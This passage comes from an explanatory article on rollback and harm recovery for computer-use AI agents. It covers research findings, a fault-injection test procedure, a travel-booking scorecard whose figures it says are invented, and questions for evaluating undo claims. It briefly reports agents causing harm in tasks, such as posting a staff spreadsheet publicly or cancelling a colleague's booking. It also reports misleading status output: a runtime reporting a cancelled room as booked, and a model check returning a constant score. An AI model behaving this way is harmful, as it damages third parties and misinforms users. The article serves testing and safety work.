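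Agents rarely tried to go back unless instructed to. EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open-source agent in the test, recovered less than 1% of the time on average. Explicitly telling agents to return to the earlier state raised the recovery rate by about 18 percentage points on average across agents. The effect on task completion was much smaller. Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, while EvoCUA-32B's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. With only two runs per setting, either change could be due to chance.

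Bang and colleagues show how an almost correct restoration can mislead an agent. In one case, the agent had to align a text box in a presentation. After the recovery, the mouse pointer happened to be on the alignment button, so the agent clicked it without first selecting the text.

*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies which repairs people prefer. Its eight criteria, drawn from people's explanations of their choices, include speed, avoiding side harms, clear communication and respect for the user's choices. In a comparison of 1,130 pairs of repair plans, 230 people tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted plans to thorough ones. However, two people rating the same pair agreed little more often than chance (a kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement).

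The researchers trained a small model on these choices and used it to pick the best of ten plans written by a larger one. They tested this on 50 tasks in which a desktop was already in a harmful state. In one, the agent had posted a staff spreadsheet in a public chat channel. People preferred the resulting repairs to those of the larger model alone an estimated 67% of the time, though the preferred repair may still leave damage. Given the low agreement, an operator should write down its own priorities, such as having the agent revoke access before it explains anything.

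### A test procedure

An operator can combine these methods into a routine that covers both the runtime and the model:

1. Restore a backup on a schedule, perhaps monthly, to a separate machine. Record how old the newest usable data is and how long it takes until the application works again. Use only the credentials that would be available in a real incident.
2. Set up a test copy of the agent's surroundings, with test accounts at payment and booking services and a mailbox that receives all its e-mail.
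3. Save the state before each run, including files, database rows and the outside services' own lists of payments, bookings and messages.
4. Run the task several times without a fault, to see how much the results vary anyway. When Wang and Qi changed nothing at all, 8% of their test tasks still had a different outcome the second time.
5. Inject one fault per run. Cover the time before a call takes effect, halfway through it, after the effect but before the reply, and after the reply but before the runtime saves it. Also include a call that succeeds with the wrong arguments, since no error message will follow it.
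6. Inject faults into the compensation too. Make the service refuse the cancellation, lose the reply to a successful one, and stop the runtime between two cancellations. UndoBench left this case untested.
7. Have a second user change something nearby between the mistake and the repair, such as booking another room at the same hotel.
8. Compare the final state with the saved one and with the runs that had no fault. Sort every difference into intended results, acceptable residue and damage.

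The check itself can be faulty. On Wang and Qi's platform, a language model scored how balanced a set of training data was. They found that it returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data were. Nobody had noticed because it never reported an error. A tester can guard against this by planting a known fault, such as an extra payment, and confirming that the check detects it.

After a restore, the tester should also let the task continue, as Bang and colleagues did. A database can match its saved copy row by row while the agent's context still contains a booking that no longer exists.

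If a model makes the repair, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% after 20 successes in 20 runs. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure. Fixed code that reads from a log behaves the same way each time, so testing it with many different faults is more useful than repeating one.

### A scorecard for the trip

The table applies the procedure to the agent that books a $420 flight that is refundable for 24 hours, a $300 hotel room with a $45 cancellation fee, and a car. The results and frequencies are invented, and the cases don't overlap.

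| Test | Cases per 1,000 trips | Damage repaired | Nothing else harmed | Trip booked | User told correctly | Residue per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car company refuses the booking | 50 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | $45 |
| The hotel's confirmation gets lost | 5 | Yes, one booking exists | Yes | Yes | Yes | $0 |
| The hotel's cancellation page fails during the rollback, and nobody calls in time | 2 | Flight only | Yes | No | Yes | $300 |
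| The runtime crashes just after the hotel cancels | 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No, it reports the room as still booked | $45 |
| The agent books the wrong dates, and the traveller notices after 30 hours | 5 | Hotel only | Yes | No | Yes | $465 |
| A colleague has a room at the same hotel on the same dates | 2 | Flight only | No, the runtime cancels the colleague's room | No | No | $345 |

In the last case, the runtime searched for the booking by date and cancelled the colleague's by mistake. The company pays the $45 fee for that cancellation and loses $300 on the room it meant to cancel.

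Over 1,000 trips, the residue comes to $5,910, of which refused cars account for $2,250. If the agent tried to book the car before the hotel, a refusal would leave only the flight to cancel, at no charge. Wrong dates cost slightly more, $2,325, though they occur a tenth as often. If the itinerary e-mail asked travellers to check the dates within 24 hours, and all of them did, those five cases would cost $225.

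The crash and the colleague's room account for only $735, but the builder should fix them first because they are faults in the runtime. After a restart, the runtime should look up the booking before it reports anything, and it should cancel by confirmation number. It is reasonable to require that the agent harm no one else and tell the user the truth in every run, and to set a dollar limit for residue. Averaging all the columns would hide failures such as a colleague arriving at a hotel without a room.

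### Judging a product's claim to offer undo

Somebody choosing a product can ask the following questions, and can answer most of them in an afternoon with a test account:

1. What does the undo leave alone? Have the agent change one file with its editing tool and another with a shell command, then undo both.
2. What happens to effects outside the system? Have the agent e-mail a test address, then see whether the product had held the message, sends a correction or does nothing.
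3. Does fixed code carry out the undo, or does a model? For a model, ask how often it repairs errors, which is a different figure from how often it completes tasks.
4. How long do the saved copies last, and can any credential within the agent's reach delete them?
5. Does the undo overwrite later work? Edit the same file by hand before undoing the agent's change.
6. What happens if the undo stops halfway? Cut the network connection while it runs.
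7. Can the user reverse the undo?
8. Does the product list what it couldn't undo, with amounts and deadlines, and does the list come from the runtime's records or from the model?
9. What do the published success rates count? Ask who chose the errors, how many runs there were, and whether the figures leave out errors that nobody knew how to fix.

Published research won't answer these questions for most products. Of the 435 works in the survey *Always-On Agents*, only 27 expose any rollback mechanism, and none reports how often recovery succeeded after the state had become corrupted, or what it cost. The survey included a specific search for work on rollback and related topics, so the low count is unlikely to result from a poorly targeted search, though the survey describes it as an estimate and not a census. The share of works with a rollback mechanism rose from none in 2023 to just under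 10% in 2026.
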